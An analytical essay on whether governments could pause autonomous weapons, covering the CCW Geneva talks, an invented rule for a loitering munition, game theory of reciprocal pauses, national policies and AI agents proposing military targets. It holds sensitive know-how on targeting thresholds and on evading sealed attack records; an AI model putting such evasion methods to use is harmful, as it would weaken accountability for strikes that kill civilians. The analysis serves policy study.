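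Some delegations still wanted to weaken it. Israel asked for the measures to apply only "where appropriate", as examples of practical tools. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The draft no longer limited the number of attacks, and Norway and Nigeria wanted that limit restored. Norway called the limit a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intent, since someone would have to reauthorise it after a set number of strikes.

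Under the December draft, states would have to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians, but an officer needs a specific limit on how long a munition may search. A rule could set one by capping the expected number of mistaken attacks per launch, which is the software's error rate multiplied by the number of civilian vehicles the munition is likely to pass. Suppose tests have shown that the software mistakes at most one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, and the army will accept one mistaken attack in 100 launches. The munition may then pass ten civilian vehicles per flight, which allows a search of 20 minutes on a lane where one comes by every two minutes, or 100 seconds on a main road where one comes by every ten seconds.

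### Stopping, testing and answering for it

The December draft says that states should ensure they can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a munition that blows itself up after 20 minutes would satisfy the clause even if nobody could call it off before then.

States also disagree about changes made while a weapon is in flight. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal* (2026), urged delegates to keep an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission limits. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law, arguing that software may lawfully adjust itself within limits that people have set in advance.

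The December draft calls for realistic simulations in testing but sets no pass mark. By July 2026 the draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability was the closest it came to requiring records. Without recordings, investigators of a wrongful strike may have only the wreckage to examine, as they did at first in Zaporizhzhia.

Nearly everyone accepts that people, not machines, are responsible for what a weapon does, but they disagree about what a responsible person must have done. Under draft articles that the United States and six allies submitted, a soldier may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful would depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what alternatives the soldier has and how urgent the situation is. This is a reasonable description of the duty,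 but a court would have little to judge a launch against unless the army had also written down limits.

### A sample rule for one munition

The following invented rule covers a loitering munition that can search for armoured vehicles for up to 20 minutes. The rule distinguishes open areas, where civilians live or travel, from closed areas, which civilians have left.

1. When the munition selects its own target, it may attack only tanks and other tracked armoured vehicles. An operator who wants to attack anything else must choose it personally.
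2. The commander sets a search area of at most four square kilometres and may send no more than four munitions into it on one authorisation.
3. Someone must have observed the area in the past 30 minutes. In an open area, the commander may launch only if no more than ten civilian vehicles are likely to pass during the search. An area is closed only if the commander expects fewer than one civilian vehicle in ten hours.
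4. In an open area, an operator watches the video and can stop the attack. If the link fails, the munition may finish an attack that the operator has already confirmed, provided that impact is less than ten seconds away. Otherwise it flies to an empty spot and destroys itself. In a closed area, it may go on searching without a link.
5. Testers who do not work for the manufacturer must show the software 3,000 civilian vehicles without one mistaken selection, in each kind of light and weather in which the army will use it. They repeat this after any material change to the recognition software.
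6. The launching unit keeps the settings, the software version, its observation of the area and any video it received.
7. A named officer signs each launch and answers for the choice of area. The head of the testing body answers for the test results.

### A lost link and a bus

If jamming cuts the link eight minutes into a flight over an open area, before the operator has confirmed a target, the munition destroys itself. An enemy who can jam the whole area can defeat every munition this way, and jamming is the main reason for wanting autonomous targeting. Under this rule, armies therefore lose most of the benefit near inhabited places and keep it in fields that civilians have fled. A commander losing a battle would be tempted to call an inhabited area closed. The main protection against that is the signed record of what someone saw there, which only works if someone later reads it.

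If a civilian bus drives into the area, the munition is not permitted to select it, even if the bus carried soldiers that morning, because buses are not on the list. The software could still mistake the bus for a tank, though the tests have made that unlikely. A greater danger is that the bus will be passing a real tank when the munition strikes.

If ten vehicles each pass the tank during a 20-minute search and each spends ten seconds within range of the blast, the chance that one is there at impact is about 8 percent. The chance that the weapon mistakenly selects one of them as its target is about 1 percent. Better recognition software does not reduce the larger risk, but an operator with a link to the weapon can wait ten seconds for a vehicle to pass, which is why the rule requires a link in open areas. In a closed area with one vehicle every ten hours, the chance that a vehicle is within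 range of the blast at impact falls to about one in 3,600.

The rule also fails when a tank crew in a closed area climbs out to surrender after the link is lost, because the munition attacks the tank with the crew standing next to it. Engineers could make the software hold fire whenever it detects people outside a vehicle, but infantry often walk beside tanks, so the enemy could protect every tank with a few soldiers on foot. An army would have to choose between endangering surrendering crews and losing targets.

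### Twelve years of talks

The talks began in 2014 as informal meetings of experts, and CCW states set up the formal group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. In November 2023, states told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the UN (2025) record. That wording let governments work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty.

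Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, later told delegates that it had met formally for ten days a year for three years, and that he had also held many informal consultations. His report is in the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The group finished its work at its last session, which began on 31 August 2026. The agreement is officially dated Friday 4 September, but that evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock" so that delegates could continue, and they finished in the early hours of 5 September.

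### The argument over three words

Until that session, the text required "human judgement and control" in the use of the weapons. The chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. The word "human" may now apply only to "judgment", whereas it clearly applied to both nouns before.

Israel welcomed the change because it thought people were likely to read the original pairing as a demand for continuing human control while the weapon operates. Pakistan objected that the new wording suggested a machine could control itself. Norway was "very skeptical" but willing to accept the reversal if the rest of the passage made clear what humans had to do. The United States had already told the UN in 2024 that control could work through software. It also argued that an operator can have control without exercising much judgment, for example when they can direct everything a weapon does but reflexively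 press a button to approve its recommendations. Hawley saw the same reflexive approval in Patriot crews.

A related dispute over when the human's duty ends has more practical effect. The chair's draft allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects of an attack that it will comply with the law. Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation.

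An officer who launches the sample munition at nine o'clock after a careful check has met the chair's condition, even if a bus arrives ten minutes later. Under Ireland's wording, the officer must still be able to act when the bus arrives. Pakistan pointed out that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act.

Singapore replied that nobody could intervene meaningfully in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that when the law calls for a fresh judgment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon then, but that it was not asking for constant control. It pointed to the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I, which requires reassessment as circumstances change.

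Singapore's example is good, but it covers only short engagements. A munition that searches for 20 minutes gives an operator plenty of time, and rules could set stricter requirements for weapons that fly longer. The ICRC took a position between the two, saying that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

### What changed before adoption

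The final wording keeps the reversed order. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for several late cuts. These include the loss of the requirement for human verification of targets, which UNN reported.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
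| Body of law | International law, humanitarian law in particular | Narrower |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply | States refrain from it | Clause removed |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Required | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Officers give them due regard | Reference removed |
| Design and development | Mentioned | References removed |

According to the UN transcript for 3 September, the chair removed the clause on manufacture and transfer and left it for possible negotiations. He explained that some delegations refused the word "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the text.

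It is less clear how far the law has narrowed. Human Rights Watch writes that only humanitarian law remains, while the chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway thought similar American wording would still cover human rights law where it applies in war.

The text keeps a definition, which the chair explained in detail on the last evening. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon falls inside it if soldiers set only a class of targets and the weapon decides which objects in that class to attack, but apparently falls outside it if soldiers chose the particular formation to be attacked. The munition sent at a particular column of tanks, which the American directive can treat as semi-autonomous, would therefore probably fall outside the Geneva definition too.

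The group agreed on the text but not on its legal force. Türkiye joined the consensus after stating, according to the UN transcript of that evening, that the text creates no new obligations, that "must" refers only to duties each state already has, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. But Human Rights Watch and the ICRC valued the elements mainly as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

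### What the November conference decided

The number of states in favour of a treaty grew quickly. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. By the middle of the review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations before the conference opened (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The CCW decides by consensus, so majority support is not enough to start negotiations there.

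The main objectors, Russia, Israel and the United States, all regard existing humanitarian law as sufficient. Russia told the preparatory meeting that this law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for further limits. It accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. The United States prefers to spell out how existing law applies and points to its own directive as an example. The three favour different amounts of detail. The American draft articles contain specific duties, whereas Russia would leave almost everything to national discretion.

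The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The expert group has two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews.

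The result is some progress on the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. It falls well short of the binding rules that, according to Mother Jones, the ICRC wanted drafted within a year. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, and had said almost the same of the previous review conference (ICRC, 2021).

### Leaving the CCW

States that want a treaty could write one without the objectors, as they did for anti-personnel landmines. In May 1996 a CCW conference tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty,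 and it took effect in March 1999, less than three years after the CCW conference.

The mine ban did a lot of good, even among states that stayed outside it. More than 160 countries joined, and the number of countries producing anti-personnel mines fell from over 50 to about a dozen. But Russia, China and the United States never joined, and Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, moved to leave. Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for.

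Germany has preferred to keep negotiations in the CCW because it thinks a treaty without the main military powers would achieve little. The United States has also warned that work in other forums could produce separate sets of rules. Germany is right that a treaty made outside the CCW would not restrain Russia, whose army its munitions in Lithuania are meant to deter. Its objection is weaker against a narrow treaty that banned only autonomous weapons aimed at people. The German defence ministry defines lethal autonomous weapons as only those meant mainly to kill people, so Germany could sign such a treaty and keep its anti-tank munitions.

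As a middle course, supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could use the two years in Geneva to write a text and then ask the UN General Assembly to vote on it. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did something similar after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted the finished text days later by 154 votes to 3. In October 2026, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, though some of them may have meant a non-binding one. The United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty, but its vote would be harder to get for an autonomous weapons treaty.

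The choice of forum depends mostly on the treaty's purpose. A treaty meant to restrain the armies now using these weapons needs their governments to take part, so the CCW is the better place despite its record. If the aim is to settle what the other hundred or so states will buy and sell, those states could start without waiting for consensus.

### How long a pause would last

A government that paused autonomous targeting until states agreed would wait until late 2028 at the earliest, when the new mandate ends. An adopted protocol becomes law only when it enters into force, which took 33 months for the blinding laser protocol. At that pace, a binding protocol adopted in November 2028 would take effect around September 2031, nearly five years from now, and only for the states that had joined.

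Those dates assume that the next round succeeds, but no round since 2014 has produced binding rules. If each two-year round had a one in four chance of ending in agreement, which is a guess, the average wait for a text would be eight years, and there would be a 42 percent chance of still having no text at the end of 2032.

| Pause ends when | Earliest likely end | If nobody agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
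| CCW states adopt an instrument | Late 2028 | It continues |
| A binding CCW protocol takes effect | 2031 | It continues |
| A treaty outside the CCW takes effect, at the pace of the mine ban | Mid-2029 | It continues |
| A government adopts its own rules | 2028 | The government decides |
| A fixed date arrives | The date chosen | The weapon returns without rules |

A fixed expiry date limits what states lose by waiting, but it also changes who gains from delay. If a pause lasts until states agree, opponents of the weapon can prolong it by refusing every compromise. With a fixed date, supporters only have to stall until it passes, which they could easily do in Geneva.

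National rules avoid this, because a ministry can write them without other governments' consent. The German ministry produced its principles for armed drones within two months of opening its consultation, and the biologists took 23 months from their letter to the final guidelines, so a year or two is realistic. A ministry could also remove the reward for stalling by deciding in advance that, if the deadline passes without agreed rules, the munition returns under strict default limits like those in the sample rule. The ministry could relax those limits only after publishing test results.

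Austria warned in Geneva that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. That could happen if each defence ministry writes rules to fit the weapons it has already bought. But the group of states negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has spent three years on a text that sets no maximum area, search time or error rate. If a few armies published their own limits, the group would have figures to debate before its mandate ends in 2028.

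## Would a pause hold while other states go ahead?

A government could write its own rules in a year or two, but its rivals would not have to stop in the meantime. Whether it could safely wait depends on how much they would gain by going ahead alone, and on whether they would also stop if they trusted it to. In Europe, much of the gain comes from using weapons that keep working when jamming cuts the link to their operators.

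### Why jamming favours autonomy

The drones in Zaporizhzhia showed that jamming cannot cut off a weapon that has no radio link to an operator. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators. The arms-control researcher Alexander Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that such weapons could make up for a shortage of troops and that cheap ones are expendable.

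The incentive to remove the operator depends on how often the enemy jams. Suppose a drone with an operator hits its target 40 percent of the time when the link works and 5 percent of the time under jamming, while an autonomous drone hits 20 percent of the time either way. With these invented figures, the drone with an operator does better on average until the enemy jams about 57 percent of flights. An army that jams well therefore gives its enemy a reason to remove the operator, even if it has paused its own autonomous weapons.

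Terminal guidance weakens that reason. If it raised the operator's hit rate under jamming from 5 to 15 percent, the break-even point would rise from 57 to 80 percent of flights. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, though the cable limits their range. A pause that leaves these alternatives in use gives up much less military capability than one that stops every drone with AI on board.

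Autonomy may not protect a drone from every kind of interference. In May 2026 a stray Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* mentions as one possible explanation that Russian jamming had confused the drone's autonomous systems.

### Two kinds of contest

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to pause autonomous munitions or field them. Each cell in the tables below lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better.

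In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by fielding the weapon whatever the other does.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A fields | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by fielding and 3 by pausing. If B fields, A gets 1 by fielding and 0 by pausing. B faces the same payoffs, so both field and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

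In an assurance game, each state prefers to pause if the other does.

| Assurance game | B pauses | B fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A fields | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that a state that fields the weapon alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because its rival would copy the weapon within months. A now does better to pause if B pauses, but it still does better to field if B fields, so it has to guess what B will do. If q is the probability that B pauses, pausing is worth 3q to A and fielding is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so pausing is better when q is above one half.

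Promises can help in an assurance game because they can make a state more confident that its rival will also pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by breaking its own promise even if it fully believes its rival's.

Governments make this choice repeatedly, so a pause can hold even in a prisoner's dilemma if each state keeps pausing for as long as the other does. Suppose that once either state discovers cheating, both field the weapon for good and get 1 a year. A government that weights each year at 80 percent of the year before should keep its word if its rival would discover cheating within four years. A government at war cares far more about this year than the next. One that halved the weight each year should keep its word only if its rival would discover cheating within one year.

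### Evidence that would tell them apart

The two tables differ in how much a state gains by fielding the weapon alone, which armed forces could estimate. The gain is large if the advantage lasts for years, and small if the rival soon copies the weapon or finds a defence. Ukrainian crews first brought down an autonomous Molniya within about two months of the start of Russian tests, so the advantage may be short-lived, but shooting down some drones does not amount to an effective defence.

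The reasons officials give are weaker evidence of whether a state would pause if its rival did. A government that wants autonomous weapons only because its rival will have them could accept neither side having them, while one that wants them to protect its own soldiers would want them anyway. But a state in a prisoner's dilemma gains most when its rival pauses and it does not, so it has reason to sound willing to pause even if it isn't.

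Actions that require some sacrifice are better evidence of whether a state would honour a joint pause. A state that would honour one might propose it, publish its trial results or let foreigners inspect its weapons. A state that prepares in secret while it negotiates, as the Soviet Union must have done before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, probably expects to gain by going first. No major military power appears to have offered its rivals a reciprocal pause on autonomous targeting, so the most direct test has not yet happened.

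### British, Dutch and NATO policy

British ministers have described their policy in increasingly loose terms. In September 2017 the armed forces minister, Mark Lancaster, guaranteed that "real people" would operate British weapons, according to ZDNet's *UK bans fully autonomous weapons after Elon Musk letter*. By November 2021 the stated policy was that Britain used no lethal force without "context-appropriate human involvement", and Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons* reports that a minister declined to go further. In June 2023 another minister, James Cartlidge, said that Britain had no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and did not intend to develop them (News' *UK minister*, 2023). He required context-appropriate human involvement in "weapons which identify, select and attack targets", so he evidently expected Britain to have weapons that could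 do all three.

In June 2026 Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that British defence officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets. Around the same time the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested that taking the human out of the decision might be necessary in exceptional circumstances. TecnoAndroid linked his remark to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026), which opened in February, but that review was mainly about red tape. It invited evidence as part of a drive to cut the administrative costs of regulation to business by 25 percent. In the summary, the ministry asks for rules that are "as permissive and simple as possible" and does not mention who chooses targets.

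No decision to lift the requirement appears to be public. According to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, the defence minister Luke Pollard still promised context-appropriate human involvement in a parliamentary answer reported in December. That phrase could cover an officer who sets a search area and never sees the target, so ministers could change the practice a great deal and still use the same wording.

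The reasons British officials give fit both tables. One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". In April 2024 the defence minister Lord Minto rejected a treaty as "a gift to our adversaries" (Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons* (2024)). Both feared that Britain would be the only side to hold back, which is what a state in an assurance game fears. But Pollard said that autonomous weapons extend what the armed forces can do and reduce the risk to their personnel, which would be true even if Russia gave them up.

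British spending suggests that the government does not expect a pause. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that the defence plan sets aside over $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030, and that in August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement to train British military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. The article supports mandatory testing but concedes that guardrails can put an army at a disadvantage against an enemy without them. In *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), Overton criticises the defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If he is right, Britain would struggle to tell whether changing who chooses targets had led to more civilian deaths.

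The Netherlands wants binding international rules and is arming itself in the meantime. In June its defence ministers set a goal for unmanned weapons to carry out more than half of its forces' strikes within five years, according to Nieuws.nl's *Onbemande systemen worden de norm bij de Nederlandse krijgsmacht* (2026). Many unmanned weapons have operators, so this is not a target for autonomy. The Dutch government's *Risico's en regulering van onbemenste systemen en AI* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 15 October, responds to the defence committee's question about how the cabinet deals with risks, including safety and legal responsibility, when it develops, buys and uses unmanned systems.

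After the Geneva conference in November, the defence ministry said the Netherlands would have liked more ambitious agreements and would keep pressing for binding ones (Blik op Nieuws' *Afspraken over autonome wapensystemen stap dichterbij*). The Netherlands resembles a state in an assurance game that doubts its rivals. It would welcome a joint limit, but it is not publicly known to have held back any autonomous function of its own.

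Semafor reports that other NATO countries are also debating whether to relax their ethical constraints on these weapons. The principles of lawfulness, responsibility and accountability in NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 do not prevent this, because none of them requires a person to choose each target. A small member would lose less by pausing because it could rely partly on its allies' weapons, but only as long as some allies did not pause.

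### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

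Those two sentences set very different limits. When a munition picks out a tank, software has made a military decision, but nobody would call the strike a major operation. The broad wording would therefore require a person to have some part in every choice of target, while the narrow wording would let every munition in an offensive select its own targets once a general had ordered the offensive.

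China's account is even more general. According to its state news agency, Xinhua, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). No written text released after the talks contains the agreement Bessent described. Fakti's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* noted that Bessent left it unclear whether a written mechanism existed. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

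The two governments did better in November 2024. The White House said that President Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China's summary of the meeting included the same point, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*. Matching summaries do not force either side to comply, but each can quote them back at the other. Bessent's remarks are hard to use that way. He also runs the Treasury, not the Pentagon, whose Directive 3000.09 still allows senior officials to approve a munition that chooses its own targets.

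### Why inspectors cannot see the mode

Even a clearly worded agreement would leave each side wondering whether the other was complying. A drone with neither a cockpit nor an antenna is probably autonomous, but a drone with an antenna may also have an autonomous mode. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

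Inspecting a weapon's code would not settle whether a state was observing the pause. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, sets out the usual objections: states would never allow such an intrusive inspection, even well-documented software is hard to interpret, and a state could disguise or encrypt the code. Even if an inspector understood the code, that knowledge would hold only until the weapon's next software update.

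Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed that states instead be required to prove, after an attack, that a person had decided on it. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants these weapons banned.

### Sealed records of each attack

Their proposal works like this for a remotely controlled drone that fires missiles:

1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, the operator's hands and every command. The operator and the commander each hold a physical key that identifies them, and the weapon will not work without these keys.
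2. When the operator selects a target and orders the attack, the console saves the recording from just before and during those commands. The state keeps this file.
3. A tamper-proof device at the console stores a "hash" of the file and the time of the order. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is open for anyone to examine.
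4. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the drone, which also logs when the missile is fired.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit regularly, check the boxes and copy the hashes.

Suppose a missile kills people at a market and witnesses suspect that no one chose the target. The organisation asks the state for its file and recomputes the hash. If it matches the stored hash, nobody has altered the file since the attack, and investigators can see what the operator saw. If the drone fired before the time of the order, the order cannot have caused the shot. Until it requests a file, the organisation holds only "strings of gibberish", so it has no military secrets to leak.

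The file would also show how carefully the operator reviewed the target. War on the Rocks cites reports from Gaza of officers spending only 20 seconds on a target that AI had identified. Investigators could use a sealed recording to time such a review and see what was on the screen.

### Ways round the records

A matching hash proves that the file has not changed since the console sealed it, but the file may have been false from the start. A state could feed the console a staged recording of an operator at work. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and say only that the evidence could be made hard to forge.

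Loitering munitions are harder to verify than drones that fire missiles and return. The explosion would destroy the munition's glass box, and a jammed munition could not transmit its log beforehand. A state could have an operator confirm a tank on the screen, seal that file, and let the munition choose a different target after the link failed. Investigators would then have to compare the video with the crater.

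Gubrud (2014) suggested checking attack records at random as well as investigating suspicious attacks. If 5 percent of a state's recorded attacks lacked a genuine human decision, and inspectors could recognise those records, checking 59 at random would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But these checks would miss attacks with munitions from a secret stockpile, because the records cover only weapons that the state has registered.

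Gubrud and Altmann saw a "significant risk" that states would secretly prepare autonomous modes for weapons they had declared to be under human control, but argued that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing, which would be difficult to hide. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2013, because engineers can test recognition software on recorded video, and the Swedish trial in January needed only a small drone and a snow-covered range.

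The scheme would therefore catch some cheating after an attack but very little before it. That might be soon enough in a long peace, because a state that used the mode would risk exposure and its rival could respond. But a state at war could refuse to let the inspectors in. Gubrud argued that no state would risk being caught for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits", but Russian drones already benefit from flying without a link.

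### What one state can pause alone

Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers without any inspections. Armies would gain little by breaking them. A government could likewise choose the scope of a pause by considering how much it would lose if every rival carried on.

A country at peace could probably bear a pause on weapons that select people as targets. Its army could still attack enemy soldiers with weapons that a person aims, and use autonomous munitions against tanks. If a rival fielded drones that hunt infantry, the army would have to defend its troops with shelters, guns and interceptors, and its own infantry-hunting drones would be a poor substitute for these defences. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calls the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that "must not be crossed", as Blanchard quotes him.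 A government that agrees does not need to wait for other states before it pauses.

Giving up autonomous attacks on people is a greater disadvantage in a war like Ukraine's, where drones attack individual soldiers every day and jamming often breaks the drones' links to their operators. An army short of infantry might lose positions as a result. States therefore have a reason to adopt such a rule before a war, when their armies can plan and train around it, though they may still face pressure to drop it once fighting starts.

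Munitions that search for armoured vehicles under jamming may be the only way to stop an advance once links have failed. A state that gave them up alone could lose territory, so a lasting pause on them needs to be mutual. A state can reduce the risk by keeping the disabled software tested and ready. If this raised the payoff for pausing alone in the assurance game from 0 to 0.8, because the state could catch up quickly, the state should pause if it thought its rival was more than 17 percent likely to do the same. Without that readiness, the threshold would be 50 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, readiness would not change the best choice. A rival may also mistake readiness for preparation to cheat.

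European governments are unlikely to get Russia to pause in return, because it would have to give up drones it is already using. The United States and China have a better chance of agreeing to a pause, because they are not fighting each other. They could start by publishing matching statements on who must choose a target, as they did in 2024 on who must decide to use nuclear weapons.

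## Could the same sequence govern military AI agents?

A joint statement that people must choose targets would leave much military AI unaffected, because a person already approves the targets that such software proposes. The software narrows down what that person sees before they decide. Armed forces are starting to give this work to AI agents, which use other software and take actions to complete multi-step tasks with little direction along the way. One agent might read the night's satellite images, compare them with intercepted radio traffic, look up each site in a database and put a ranked list of targets on a commander's screen. Another might work inside computer networks, fixing vulnerabilities in its own side's systems or disabling an enemy's.

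### What the Pentagon already uses

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, called the plan "an interoperable network of AI agents" and said it would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision, NDTV reported.

Maven already does part of this. Stanley has demonstrated how it identifies potential targets and moves them into a queue for military leaders to consider. Staff used to do the same job across eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN's Lyngaas cites people familiar with the operations in the war with Iran, who said that AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. It is unclear how many steps Claude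 took by itself between reading the data and flagging a target, so it may not have been an agent in the full sense.

Officials mostly describe the gains in terms of speed. Stanley (2026) told a House committee in May that the number of Maven users had grown fourfold and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran the 2025 bombing campaign against Iran, said his command had built a system that could attack more than a thousand targets a day, and that his successor was using it. These figures don't measure how many of the targets were correct.

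AI might also catch mistakes. Some targeting experts hope that software will check each proposed target against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab, which had stood behind its own wall for about a decade.

### Why an agent is harder to pause than a munition

A munition's autonomous mode serves one purpose, and engineers can disable it without affecting anything else. The model inside an agent may also translate documents, summarise reports and write code, and a ministry that switched off the model would lose all of these functions. If it banned only target proposals, it would have to define a proposal. An analyst can ask the model which of forty buildings is most likely to be a headquarters, and the answer is in effect a target recommendation.

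A halt on autonomous targeting is harder to define for a network of agents. Suppose one agent detects vehicles, a second matches them to military units and a third ranks the units by importance. The third agent's ranking works as a target list even if no agent has permission to propose a target. A halt would have to cover what reaches the commander, whichever component produced it.

Updates create another problem, because test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Showing that an error rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 error-free cases. If an agent has ten functions and an expert needs half an hour to prepare and check each case, testing them all takes 1,500 hours, most of a working year for one person. The ministry would have to repeat this for every new version or keep using an old one without the maker's corrections.

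A halt on autonomous weapons would not stop Lavender or an agent that only recommends targets. The House Armed Services Committee wants to bring mission planning under Directive 3000.09. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a big change.

The gap matters more when armies combine the two technologies. Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May that the Pentagon was integrating AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. For example, an officer might approve an agent's suggestion to send munitions over a certain valley, where the munitions' own software would choose which tanks to strike.

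Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, sees a similar difficulty across military AI. He said AI is creeping into so many areas that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026).

### What an approval button shows

The Pentagon usually answers that people make the decisions. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Hegseth told senators in the spring. The House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission examined that assurance at a hearing on 16 September. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists concern about the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval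 may not be enough to show control, because AI targeting may move faster than people can check it.

At Kurilla's figure of a thousand targets a day, spending ten minutes on each would take 167 hours of review, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds a target, the time that officers in Gaza reportedly spent, one officer could approve all thousand in under six hours, and there would still be a human in the loop.

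Commanders have always approved target lists that they could not fully check, because their staff prepared them. Their approval is still useful because it identifies who is responsible. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that an inquiry into a wrongful strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI involved. This is a good defence of approval when the list is short and the commander can question the people who wrote it, but a weaker one when software produces hundreds of entries a day.

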